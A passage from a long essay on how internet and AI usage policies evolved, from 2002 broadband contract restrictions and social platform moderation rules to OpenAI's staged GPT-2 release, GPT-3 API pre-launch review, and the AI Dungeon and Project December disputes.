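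Goldman was right about the law, and US courts have not adopted Braman's proposal. But Braman's practical point does not depend on that proposal. Wu found identical bans on offensive uses, which supports the claim that switching providers would not have helped much. Neither study measured how often providers punished lawful political speech. A clause that a company never enforces may still discourage some customers from speaking, but it does less harm than its text alone suggests.

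### Broadband contracts: servers, private networks and shared connections

Wu was mainly interested in restrictions on what customers could connect or run at home. The survey covered the ten largest US cable operators and six major operators of DSL, which provides broadband over telephone lines. The shares of operators with each restriction were as follows.

| Restriction in Wu's survey | Cable operators | DSL operators |
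|---|---|---|
| Using a virtual private network | 10% | 0% |
| Attaching Wi-Fi equipment | 10% | 0% |
| Home networking | 40% | 0% |
| Operating a server or providing public information | 100% | 33% |
| Any commercial use | 100% | 33% |
| Overusing bandwidth | 100% | 33% |
| Reselling the connection | 100% | 33% |

The figure for servers on cable is slightly too high, because Wu exempts Time Warner in a footnote. Some bans were also broader than others. Cox prohibited servers "of any type". AT&T Broadband's ban also covered file sharing, games and anything else that provided content to people outside the home. Among the DSL companies, Verizon prohibited only dedicated or commercial servers, and Sprint told customers that they could run a web server.

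A virtual private network (VPN) is a secure connection that lets someone at home reach an employer's network. Cox treated VPNs as a business use and banned them, as Comcast had already done. When a customer complained in 2001, Comcast answered that heavy VPN traffic could disrupt other subscribers' connections, and offered a professional service at $95 a month.

Four cable companies (AT&T, Comcast, Adelphia and MediaOne) limited the number of computers that could share a connection. AT&T, the harshest, called connecting extra computers "theft of service", warned of civil and criminal penalties, and prohibited Wi-Fi equipment. Verizon and Sprint expressly allowed home networks.

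The operators' best argument for these bans was limited capacity. Homes in a neighborhood shared a cable connection, and most cable networks lacked equipment to limit each customer's use. The networks also had little room for outgoing traffic. Cox, for example, sold a service with a maximum download speed 12 times its upload speed. A home server sends data out, potentially all day, so a few of them could slow the connection for everyone nearby. DSL customers did not share a line in the same way, and DSL operators imposed fewer restrictions, which fits this explanation.

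Wu accepted that managing capacity was a legitimate goal but objected to banning particular applications to achieve it. An operator could sell faster and slower services, or limit the total data each customer used, and let customers decide how to use their connections. Someone who wanted to play online games would then buy more bandwidth instead of permission to play. A ban on servers also affected people who used very little capacity, and it discouraged developers from inventing programs that needed home computers to send as well as receive. Operators had little reason to consider the loss of these programs, because it mostly affected other people.

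Wu had the better argument on VPNs and shared connections. Two computers in one house do not necessarily use more data than one, and Comcast was willing to carry VPN traffic for a higher price, which suggests it wanted to charge business users more. The server bans are harder to judge. In November 2002 Cox warned customers who downloaded more than 2 gigabytes a day or 30 a month, so at least one cable company could measure individual use. But a monthly limit doesn't prevent congestion at busy hours, and equipment that could manage traffic more precisely was not yet widely used. Wu accepted that restrictions on applications might serve as a stopgap. A narrow limit on heavily used servers was a defensible stopgap in 2002, but AT&T's ban went much further, covering almost anything that served outsiders.

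Most bans on VPNs and sharing did not last. Comcast told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in May 2002 that it had removed its VPN restriction, and Cox reported a similar change a year later. Operators also withdrew most limits on home networks. Wu attributes this to the difficulty of enforcing them and to the FCC's attention, although the commission had not ordered the companies to change their contracts. An operator could not easily see how many computers were behind a home router, and customers were buying routers anyway.

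Some operators could still restrict applications without relying on the contract. A network can block a port, one of the numbered channels that programs use to communicate. *The Internet Is Not a Big Truck* (Beverly, Bauer and Berger, 2007) describes this as a simple and cheap way to control traffic. It also notes that the FCC ordered one provider to stop blocking a competing telephone service. The order was issued in 2005 to Madison River, a small telephone company.

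Server bans lasted longer than the limits on VPNs and home networks. Google's fiber service had far more capacity than the cable networks of 2002, but it prohibited customers from running servers until October 2013, when it began to allow them for non-commercial use.

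## Social platforms since 2004, and what the internet record would lead one to expect

Home broadband let people upload photographs and video, and the companies hosting them had to decide what to allow. Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. Section 230 left US platforms largely free to moderate or not, and all three began with very short rules.

### Short lists become rulebooks

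In mid-2006 YouTube had 60 people reviewing the videos that users flagged. The ten who handled terms of service violations worked from one page of bullet points on subjects such as animal abuse, blood and nudity. Facebook's moderators also had about a page of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. Charlotte Willner, one of those moderators, recalled that most of the training amounted to deleting whatever made you feel bad.

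YouTube's page grew to a six-page booklet that autumn, and it kept growing as difficult cases came up. In 2007 its staff removed a video of four men beating another man in a cell, because the site banned gratuitous violence. They restored it after learning that Wael Abbas, an Egyptian human rights activist, had posted it to expose police abuse. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer in charge of YouTube's content policies, then had to write another exception to the rule.

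Facebook's rules grew for a different reason. Until 2009 most of its moderators worked in California and resembled its main users, who were American college students. That year the company began outsourcing moderation through an office in Dublin, and it later set up a team in Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who wrote the first full draft of the rules in 2009, thought that forty moderators told to delete "all racist speech" would never agree on what was racist. His draft ran to about 15,000 words and replaced such judgments with features anyone could observe. For threats of violence, Facebook's policy team later settled on time, place, method and target, and moderators removed any post that specified any three of them. By 2018 the moderators' document was more than 80 pages long.

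More detailed rules did not always lead to more deletion. By 2012 Facebook allowed attacks on institutions, including religions and countries, but not on groups of people, so "I hate Islam" could stay up but "I hate Muslims" could not. A moderator relying on instinct might well have deleted both.

Twitter resisted moderating content the longest. In its January 2009 rules, the company promised not to monitor or censor posts except in limited circumstances, and it had no internal process for reviewing them. It changed its policy after Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, for which Twitter took much of the blame. In 2015 it banned promoting violence against people because of their race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, as well as posting nude images without consent. That December it combined its scattered policies into a single set of rules.

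The three companies had no legal duty to do most of this, but they had a commercial reason, since users who feel uncomfortable spend less time on a site and advertisers pay for that time. In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argues that platforms write their community guidelines for advertisers and lawmakers as well as users. He calls the guidelines "what remains after moderation", because they record the disputes a company has been through. A Cato Institute review of the book mentions photographs of breastfeeding and posts promoting anorexia among the controversies that produced new rules.

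Growth may explain as much of platforms' rule-making as scandals do, though scandals are easier to remember. *Governing online goods* (2022) compared communities on Reddit and in the games Minecraft and World of Warcraft, and found that older, larger and more engaged communities had more written rules. That finding is a correlation, but *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) followed the rules of Reddit's communities from 2011 to 2023 and describes an "irreversible" drift from minimal rules to formal and comprehensive ones, driven partly by scale. Rules spread among communities on similar topics and through people who moderated several communities. Communities that shared many users did not end up with similar rules, and other communities did not generally follow the most prestigious ones. Volunteers run these communities, so the study can't show what a company with shareholders would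 do, and its data end before the largest platform cut back its own rules.

### Tightening from 2016, and partial loosening from 2022

The Platform Governance Archive, a project at the University of Bremen, keeps past versions of the major platforms' policies and now also collects those of generative AI services. Such archives can show when a company changed its wording, but not whether its moderators were already applying the new rule. Facebook greatly expanded its public rules in April 2018 by publishing its detailed removal guidelines, but newspapers had been printing leaked versions of its internal rules since 2012. Someone who had only the public texts would date much of Facebook's tightening several years too late.

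Even with that allowance, the platforms prohibited much more in 2021 than in 2016. Facebook began paying outside fact-checkers after the 2016 US election. Large advertisers left YouTube in 2017 after finding their ads beside extremist videos, and in 2019 YouTube banned videos that promoted racial supremacy. Twitter stopped accepting political ads in November 2019. Facebook banned Holocaust denial in October 2020 after defending its presence on the site for years. All three companies also wrote rules against false claims about Covid-19. In January 2021 they suspended Donald Trump, then still president, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol.

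Twitter was the first platform to loosen its rules, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Within weeks the company stopped enforcing its rule against Covid-19 misinformation and began readmitting suspended users. In June 2023 YouTube stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further on 7 January 2025, when it ended its US fact-checking program and rewrote its hate speech rule. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) compares the old and new wording line by line. Meta now expressly allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and to argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs. It deleted bans on describing women as household objects, on calling transgender people "it", and on blaming groups of people for spreading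 Covid-19. Some of this speech is illegal in most European countries, so Meta added a link for European users to request removal on legal grounds.

Meta also loosened its enforcement of the rules that remained. According to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*, the company said it would stop scanning most new posts for violations and rely more on users to report them. Posts that still broke the rules were therefore more likely to stay up.

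Meta's motives are disputed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, named the recent elections as a catalyst, according to Ortutay's *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (2025). Trump, who was about to return to office, said the changes were "probably" a response to his threats against Zuckerberg, according to CNN (2025). Platformer attributed them to fear of retribution from Trump and frustration with automated systems that made too many mistakes. The error rate is a good reason to scan fewer posts, but it does not explain why Meta loosened its rules on gender and immigration in particular. The political explanation for that choice is much more convincing.

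### Rules for minors moved the other way

While platforms relaxed some rules for adults, the rules for children became stricter. The usual minimum age of 13 comes from a 1998 US privacy law, which requires a parent's consent before a website collects personal data from a younger child. Most platforms found it simpler to ban younger children than to ask their parents. They enforced the ban mainly by asking for a date of birth, and a child could easily lie.

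Instagram began moving teenagers into restricted accounts in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to relax the settings. Governments then started to require more than a date of birth. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography or material encouraging self-harm to use effective age checks to keep children away from it. Australia raised the minimum age for major social media accounts to 16 on 10 December 2025. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep younger users out face penalties under the Australian law, but children and their parents do not.

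These access rules tightened in the same year that Meta loosened its main content rule, and the political pressures were different. Few politicians of any party wanted looser rules for children, but rules on hate speech and misinformation had become a partisan dispute.

### Two theories of how open systems close

Long before these events, two law professors argued that open technologies tend to become closed. Both described pressures that could shape usage policies, though neither was writing about such policies.

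In *The Generative Internet*, Zittrain (2006) observed that anyone could write a program for a personal computer and distribute it over the internet without permission. Zittrain called this quality "generativity" and credited it with most of the internet's unexpected uses. But the same openness lets strangers spread viruses. As attacks become more common, consumers begin to care more about stability than about the freedom to run any program, which adds to pressure from regulators and from businesses that already wanted more control, such as copyright owners. Zittrain thought the likely result was a market of locked-down computers and single-purpose "information appliances", and recommended compromises to prevent it, such as a computer with one mode for trusted programs and another for experiments.

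Zittrain's 2008 book, *The Future of the Internet*, used the iPhone as its main example of such an appliance because at first only Apple could add programs to it. The example was soon out of date, as Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010) pointed out in *Dr. Generative*, because Apple opened the phone to outside developers a year and twelve days after it went on sale. By early 2010 users had downloaded apps more than three billion times. Their deeper objection was that openness is a matter of degree and that a restriction in one place can increase openness elsewhere. The Apple II, Zittrain's model of an open computer, succeeded partly because it came assembled, which left its owners less to rearrange but allowed far more people to write software for it.

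This refutes the forecast about the iPhone but not the mechanism behind it. Abuse does create a demand for control, as Grimmelmann and Ohm accepted. Apple still required prior approval when it opened the phone. Outsiders could build almost anything, provided that Apple agreed, and that arrangement is hard to place on a single scale from open to closed.

The other theory comes from Tim Wu, who had surveyed broadband contracts a few years earlier. In *The Master Switch* (2010), Wu finds the same "Cycle" in the US telephone, radio and television, film and computer industries. Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo describe its stages in *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?* A new technology raises utopian hopes, and anyone can use it. Consumers grow dissatisfied with its quality or reliability, while established companies fear for their revenue. A powerful businessman then takes over the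 industry, often with the government's help, and runs it well but as a closed system. Eventually a new invention opens the system, and the Cycle starts again.

In a review for The American Prospect (2011), the sociologist Paul Starr objected that Wu never explains what drives the Cycle. Wu variously attributes it to human history in general, to capitalism, and to something peculiar to information industries. Starr also noted that all the evidence came from the United States in the 20th century, and that book publishing does not fit the Cycle. Wu also uses "closed" in different senses. He describes a second closing of the film industry in the 1980s, but that decade brought nothing like the censorship code Hollywood had adopted in the 1930s.

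Starr is a little harsh on the first point, because unhappy consumers and threatened companies at least begin to provide a mechanism, but they don't explain why an industry changes when it does or why it changes back. The objection about meaning is more serious. Starr points out that the US Post Office was a monopoly and still promoted free expression, because Congress subsidized the delivery of newspapers whatever their opinions. An industry can therefore be open to speech even if it is closed to competitors. Decherney and colleagues found a similar problem within the telephone industry, where each of Wu's three turns of the Cycle relied on a different definition of openness. They concluded that the Cycle was one of many possible cycles.

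Zittrain's theory is more useful than Wu's for understanding usage policies. It concerns what people may do with a system and identifies a cause, abuse, that researchers can look for. Wu's theory is mainly about who owns an industry, which can change without altering the rules for users.

### Five expectations for AI policies

The history of networks, internet providers and platforms suggests five expectations about AI usage policies. Each could be wrong, and each entry below includes a finding that would count against it.

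- Purpose rules fall when paying users and rivals arrive. NSFNET's research-only rule did not survive the arrival of commercial carriers. AI developers should likewise drop bans on whole areas of lawful business as customers ask for them and competitors oblige. It would count against this if developers kept such bans for years while losing customers over them. The precedent is also imperfect, because NSF's rule protected a public subsidy, and a ban meant to prevent harm does not become pointless when a rival appears.

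- Monitoring after launch replaces prior approval. Prodigy's advance screening drove some members to other services, and no large social platform has tried to do the same with human staff. AI developers should stop reviewing ordinary uses individually as their customers multiply. A developer with millions of users that still required a person to approve each ordinary application would be a clear counterexample. Automated checks are a different matter, since they cost little. Platforms already compare uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images before anyone else can see them.

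- Abuse rules accumulate with users. More people find more ways to cause harm, and larger teams of moderators need more precise instructions. Reddit's communities and Facebook's moderation manual both followed this path. AI policies should therefore name more kinds of abuse as the number of users grows. The expectation would fail if a developer's list of specific prohibitions stayed the same or shrank while its user base multiplied.

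- Providers restrict resale to protect revenue or capacity. In Wu's broadband survey, bans on resale were most common where customers shared capacity. AI developers should restrict resale and rival products from early on, and most firmly where a customer could undercut them. It would be surprising if they gave up these rules while the rules still protected significant income.

- Scandal, law and business partners bring re-tightening, first for minors. Twitter rewrote its rules after Gamergate, and YouTube after advertisers left. In December 2018 the blogging platform Tumblr banned most adult content, a few weeks after Apple had removed its app from the App Store because of child abuse images. AI developers should add restrictions soon after events of this kind, beginning with those that protect children. If they tightened their rules without any such pressure, or restricted adults long before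 minors, the expectation would be wrong.

The claim that rules tighten first for minors has the weakest support. Hate speech and harassment rules tightened between 2015 and 2021, years before most platforms did much to protect teenagers beyond asking their age. The record better supports the narrower claim that companies rarely loosen rules protecting minors, even while they loosen rules for adults.

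### The case for no common cycle

The rival expectation is that AI policies follow no common cycle, because each kind of rule responds to its own causes. Facebook is good evidence for this. It loosened its access rule between 2004 and 2006, opening from Harvard to other universities and then to anyone aged 13 or over. It then tightened its content rules for more than a decade. In 2025 Meta loosened its rule on hateful conduct while governments were tightening the rules on age.

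The platforms' content rules started loose, tightened and then partly loosened, so they did not go from tight to loose to tight either. One can get that pattern by starting with NSFNET in 1990, continuing with the early platforms and stopping in 2021, but this combines a government agency's rule about purpose with private companies' rules about content. Extending the series to 2025 adds another loosening. Reddit's communities, meanwhile, steadily accumulated rules without returning to looser ones.

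If AI rules follow a common cycle, several kinds of rule should change direction at about the same time, and at several companies. Otherwise, different kinds should change direction at different times, and each change should be traceable to something specific, such as a lawsuit or an election. Some of the five expectations, such as abuse rules accumulating and resale bans persisting, could hold with or without a cycle.

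Hindsight is also a problem. Starr suspected that Wu had watched a present-day conflict between open and closed companies and then found the same conflict throughout history. Anyone who draws up expectations for AI policies in 2026 runs the same risk, because they already know most of the AI record and may be tempted to pick internet cases that match it. The cases here are also mostly American companies that grew large. Smaller services that kept strict approval, or never wrote many rules, left less of a record. The five expectations are best used to organize a comparison. Nobody made them as predictions in 2019, so even a perfect match would be weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

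### A network carries speech, but a model produces it

The comparison between AI companies and internet companies is weakest for content rules, because an AI developer's own product writes the answer when someone asks for a story or a computer program. Network operators carry other people's messages. Gillespie describes social platforms as "neither conduit nor content", because they deliver users' posts but also select and arrange them to hold an audience's attention, though people still write the posts.

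Section 230 covers information supplied by someone else, so its protection for text written by a service's own model is doubtful. AI developers may therefore have a stronger legal reason than Facebook had to restrict content before any scandal.

AI developers can also control use by training their models to refuse requests, whereas a social platform cannot change what its users want to write and has to publish rules and remove content that breaks them. An AI developer could delete a prohibition from its usage policy and leave the model just as reluctant as before, or keep the prohibition and make the model more willing. A change in the wording of an AI policy is therefore less reliable evidence of what users can do than a change in Facebook's rules was.

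The harms also differ. A hateful post does most of its damage by reaching readers, so a platform can limit the damage by showing the post to fewer people. But instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even if only one person sees them, and removing them afterwards achieves little. For such requests, developers might move only partway from prior approval to monitoring after launch, or not at all, however many customers they have.

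The internet record should be a better guide to AI developers' rules on resale and access than to their rules on what a model may write. A broadband company that banned resale and an AI developer that bans it have much the same motive, and it makes little difference to a resale ban whether the product carries speech or generates it.

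## Staged release and approval before launch, 2019 to 2021

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, but declined to release it. AI researchers normally shared their models at the time. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* calls this the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

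OpenAI trained the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on the text of 8 million web pages. It withheld the model's weights, training code and dataset, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper. It warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. Although some researchers could already reproduce the work, OpenAI expected a delay to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

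In May OpenAI turned the delay into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each before publishing the next.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

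Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build an equivalent, and what uses it had seen so far. It also gave four research institutions early access to the full model and drew up a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing models between organizations.

The partners' results were mixed. The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda by doing so itself for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. Since the half-size model was already public, OpenAI took the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the full one. It had also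 seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by then.

Other developers built comparable models before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, and in September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) records that the full GPT-2 followed on 5 November. OpenAI had withheld it for almost nine months, and anyone could download a comparable model for the last two and a half of them. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already available, and said it had completed its staged release to give the field a test case.

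### Precaution or publicity

According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers criticized the delay as a bid for attention, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it as an attempt to set norms for publishing risky research. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

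KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) explains the publicity theory in more detail. According to the theory, news outlets would cover the research more if they could present it as dangerous, and the coverage would make OpenAI's safety work look more valuable. As evidence, the article notes that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, also called the decision a publicity stunt. It added the more practical objection that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate OpenAI's results.

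Two essays in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, disagreed about how dangerous it would be to release GPT-2 in full. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. It argued that edited photographs fool fewer people than they would have a century ago because everyone now knows about photo editing, and that the public would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been easier to produce and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever.

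The critics were mostly right about GPT-2. No known wave of machine-written fake news followed the full release, though nothing prevented one. But OpenAI could not have known this in February, and withholding the model delayed other researchers by only months. The publicity theory is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared misuse would also have wanted reporters to write about it.

Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secret between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer offered a hosted version first, in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

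### Salesforce's CTRL and its list of unwelcome uses

Salesforce released its CTRL model all at once. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) described the 1.63-billion-parameter model as the largest language model anyone had publicly released.

CTRL's download page carried an early list of forbidden uses. Keskar and colleagues wrote that people should not use the software to "promote or profit from" violence, hate and division, environmental destruction, the abuse of human rights, or the destruction of people's physical and mental health. The list was much vaguer than those in later usage policies. For example, an oil company could not have told from it whether it was allowed to use CTRL for help with its annual report.

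However, CTRL's list of prohibitions was a request rather than a binding usage policy. It appeared beneath a permissive software license that contained no such restrictions, and according to the paper, the code of conduct "has no legal force". Its purpose was to make users think about what they were doing.

Salesforce took other precautions. Experts from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, reviewed the release beforehand. The download page reproduced questions from the partnership's early draft guidance, including how a science fiction author would turn the research into a dystopian story. Users were to email Salesforce about what they were doing with the model, a form of monitoring after launch that relied on self-reporting.

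OpenAI asked for about as little. In the license in its GPT-2 repository, the company asked people to use the model responsibly and indicate clearly that the model produced their text.

### GPT-3 and the choice of an API

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI offered developers access to its next model, GPT-3, through an API, and it never released the model's weights.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. The first was revenue, which would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was GPT-3's size, which meant few organizations could have run it themselves. VentureBeat cited an estimate that the model needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory. The third was misuse, because OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the model and wanted to be able to cut off customers who used it harmfully.

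The argument about misuse is sound but incomplete. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described a later case in which it worked with Microsoft to disrupt government-backed hackers who were using its hosted models. But the same argument would have applied to the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had released only seven months before. GPT-3 was more capable, and by 2020 OpenAI also had a product to sell. That September, it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

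### Approving the customer, then the application

The API began as a private beta, free for two months. Anyone could join the waitlist, according to TNW's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), but OpenAI chose whom to admit. Companies that tried the API before launch included Reddit, the study website Quizlet and the legal research firm Casetext. By late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

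At first OpenAI seems to have relied mainly on choosing its customers. In its announcement, as it stood in July 2020, OpenAI said it had individually vetted the beta's users and would end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and similar harms, but it did not mention any check on finished products. By 18 September it had updated the announcement to describe a "mandatory production review process", which every application had to pass before going live. The review may have started before OpenAI wrote about it.

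Reviewers considered the following questions:

- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

OpenAI called an application open-ended if people could use it to generate large amounts of text on any topic. Such an application gave unvetted users nearly the same power as direct access to GPT-3. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the topics, filtering the output, capping the length of requests, or having a person check the text before anyone used it.

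ARPANET's managers had also required prior approval in the 1970s, but a sponsor who had explained the purpose of a connection could run new programs over it without asking permission again. OpenAI required separate approval for each application, which makes Apple's review of iPhone apps a closer precedent.

### The guidelines and the five-person rule

OpenAI published use case guidelines to give developers an idea of whether it would approve a product, though reviewers still decided every case individually. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for programmers, advised developers to read the guidelines before putting much time into a product. The guidelines sorted applications roughly into three grades.

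- OpenAI "almost always" approved applications with a narrow scope, such as one that answered questions from a fixed set of documents.
- It approved some other types case by case. *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the conditions for tools that summarize text. They could accept about a paragraph of input, or 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had to use OpenAI's filter to exclude unsafe content.
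- It disallowed others, including generators of tweets and Instagram posts. A reply to Harish, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, quotes a ban on applications that mislead users into believing a person is writing the responses.

A numerical limit, like the one on summaries, is easier to apply than a judgment about risk but also easier to work around. One developer in the thread asked about splitting a 600-token text into four requests and concluded that OpenAI might approve it. A developer elsewhere on the forum noticed that people could upload a long text as a reference document and then ask a question whose answer was a summary.

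OpenAI considered an application live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues and invited testers, so a company could need approval even for an internal tool. The rule also covered output that nobody read. In a thread started by Cents, a developer wanted to identify musicians in public comments with GPT-3, match the names against a database, and then discard the model's answer. OpenAI's representative replied that this still required a review. According to Tingiris, anyone who went live without one risked losing access immediately and perhaps permanently.

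OpenAI revised the guidelines four times in 2021, according to its changelog. On 26 February it clarified that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed. On 12 March it added detailed requirements for the cases it decided individually. On 4 August, a few days before it offered developers a programming model, it added material on code generation. On 15 November it revised the lists of approved and disallowed uses, added a section on content, and renamed the document "Usage guidelines".

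The changelog shows that the rules became more specific while prior approval was still in force, and that OpenAI separated content rules from purpose rules. A reviewer could approve storytelling as an app's purpose without settling which stories its users could generate. The changelog has only a line or so on each revision, so it doesn't show how many applications passed or failed because of the changes. Three days after the November revision, OpenAI ended the waitlist, though AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that OpenAI would still review applications before they went live.

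### A question-answering app goes through review

Tingiris builds an app that answers questions only from a file of answers the developer supplies, and concludes that the app falls into the "almost always" grade. A garden center, for example, could put such an app on its website to answer customers' questions about plants.

The developer and four colleagues can test the app without permission. A sixth tester would make it live, so the developer fills in OpenAI's questionnaire. OpenAI supports this use, and the app is not open-ended because it answers only from the garden center's file. The risk is mostly low, since bad advice about watering will at worst kill a plant. But a wrong answer about whether a berry is poisonous could hurt a child, so the developer removes that subject from the file and has the app refer people to a poison hotline. To limit misuse, the developer restricts the length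 of questions, turns on the content filter and caps the number of requests from each visitor. These precautions matter more than they would for an internal tool because the app is for the public.

OpenAI usually answered pre-launch review requests within one or two business days. If it refused one, it tried to explain what the developer could change, an OpenAI employee told jkane in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*. OpenAI would probably approve jkane's app.

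If the garden center gave the assistant a name and a cheerful personality, and let customers talk to it about anything, the app would become an open-ended chatbot, and OpenAI would probably refuse it. If the website also implied that the assistant was a member of staff, the app would break the rule against misleading users. The model is the same in each version, and the developer might have changed only a few lines of instructions. NSF could not tell permitted transfers from forbidden ones by looking at network traffic, whereas OpenAI's reviewers could ask developers about the purpose before any traffic began, though they still had to trust the answer.

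### AI Dungeon and Project December

Open-ended chat was the hardest use for OpenAI to control because people liked being able to talk about anything. Two disputes in 2021 tested the rules.

AI Dungeon was a text adventure game by Latitude, a startup in Utah. Players typed what they wanted their character to do, and a language model wrote what happened next. The game began with GPT-2 in 2019, and Latitude added a GPT-3 version for paying players in 2020. In April 2021 OpenAI discovered through a new monitoring system that some players were generating sexual scenes involving children, and it told Latitude to stop them.

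Latitude responded with an automated filter and said its staff could read the stories the filter flagged, including private ones. The filter blocked harmless text, such as a mention of an 8-year-old laptop, and many players were angry that employees might read their private stories. Some canceled their subscriptions. Latitude later moved its premium version to a model from AI21 Labs.

OpenAI had good reason to intervene, and few players defended the scenes it had found. Players complained instead about how Latitude enforced the ban. OpenAI had a contract with Latitude but not with the players, so it could only press Latitude to act, much as carriers in the 1990s had pressed smaller providers to deal with spammers. Latitude then had to choose between leaving private stories alone and reading them. Approving the game in advance could not have avoided this choice, because the same game produced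 both harmless and abusive stories.

Project December was a chatbot website run by Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer. Users could briefly describe a character, add a sample of how it talked, and then chat with it. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle published an article about Joshua Barbeau, who had used the site to simulate conversations with his fiancée, Jessica, years after her death. The article brought Rohrer many new users and led to a dispute with OpenAI.

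OpenAI wanted Rohrer to add a content filter, monitor conversations automatically, and stop users from creating their own characters. Rohrer refused. The characters were the point of the site. Rohrer also considered the conversations too intimate to monitor and thought adults could decide for themselves whether to talk to a machine. OpenAI ended the site's access to GPT-3 in early September, and Rohrer switched to weaker models that anyone could download.

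OpenAI's objection to such sites went beyond offensive content. *Is it allowed if I use the API*, an undated question and answer on its forum, rules out open-ended conversational AI because people could become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice. Barbeau, who was grieving for his fiancée, is an obvious example of someone who could become attached. Rohrer could fairly answer that Barbeau found the conversations comforting, but his experience could not show how the site affected other users. OpenAI would not have found that out without monitoring, so its demand for monitoring was reasonable. The ban on user-made characters is harder to defend, because it would have ended harmless conversations along with harmful ones.

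The disputes also showed that OpenAI's rules were effective only to the extent that GPT-3 was better than the alternatives. Both services survived by switching to other models, although Rohrer's users got a worse one.

### Safety, capacity or reputation

OpenAI gave safety as the main reason for its controls, and the review questions support that explanation, since almost all of them were about risk. When jkane asked whether reviewers cared how original or compelling a product was, the employee replied that the primary purpose was to ensure safety.

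Tingiris writes that approval also helped OpenAI and developers plan for the computing resources an app would need. GPT-3 was expensive to run and had tens of thousands of applicants, so OpenAI might well have needed a waitlist even if the model had been harmless. But limited capacity doesn't explain the guidelines well. OpenAI banned tweet generators, presumably because they would be useful for spam and disinformation, even though tweets are among the shortest things a model can write. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to save computing power, it would have restricted long documents first.

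Reputation is harder to separate from safety. In the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed its rules midway through a project and no longer allowed the product. A reply quoted OpenAI's documentation on the risks of chatbots, which included false medical information, racist language, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. The developer answered that none of these explained the ban on "non-platonic" responses, and that it must be there to spare OpenAI bad publicity. Another developer then described a test chatbot that had called a racist word acceptable. Such an answer would have both harmed the person reading it and embarrassed OpenAI.

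Protecting OpenAI's reputation and preventing harm can lead to different decisions when a use would embarrass the company but hurt nobody, or hurt someone without embarrassing it. Romantic chat between an adult and a fictional character is close to the first case. The developer was probably right that reputation influenced that ban, although the worry about attachment also applies. Project December is closer to the second case. The Chronicle's article was sympathetic, and OpenAI attracted criticism by cutting the site off, so concern for its image does not explain the decision well. OpenAI was also not entirely consistent, since the companies that tested the API before launch included Replika, which makes a companion chatbot.

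Scarce capacity probably explains much of the queue for access, and safety explains most of what OpenAI asked of developers after admitting them. Concern for its reputation made the company more cautious about sex and romance than the likely harm alone would justify.

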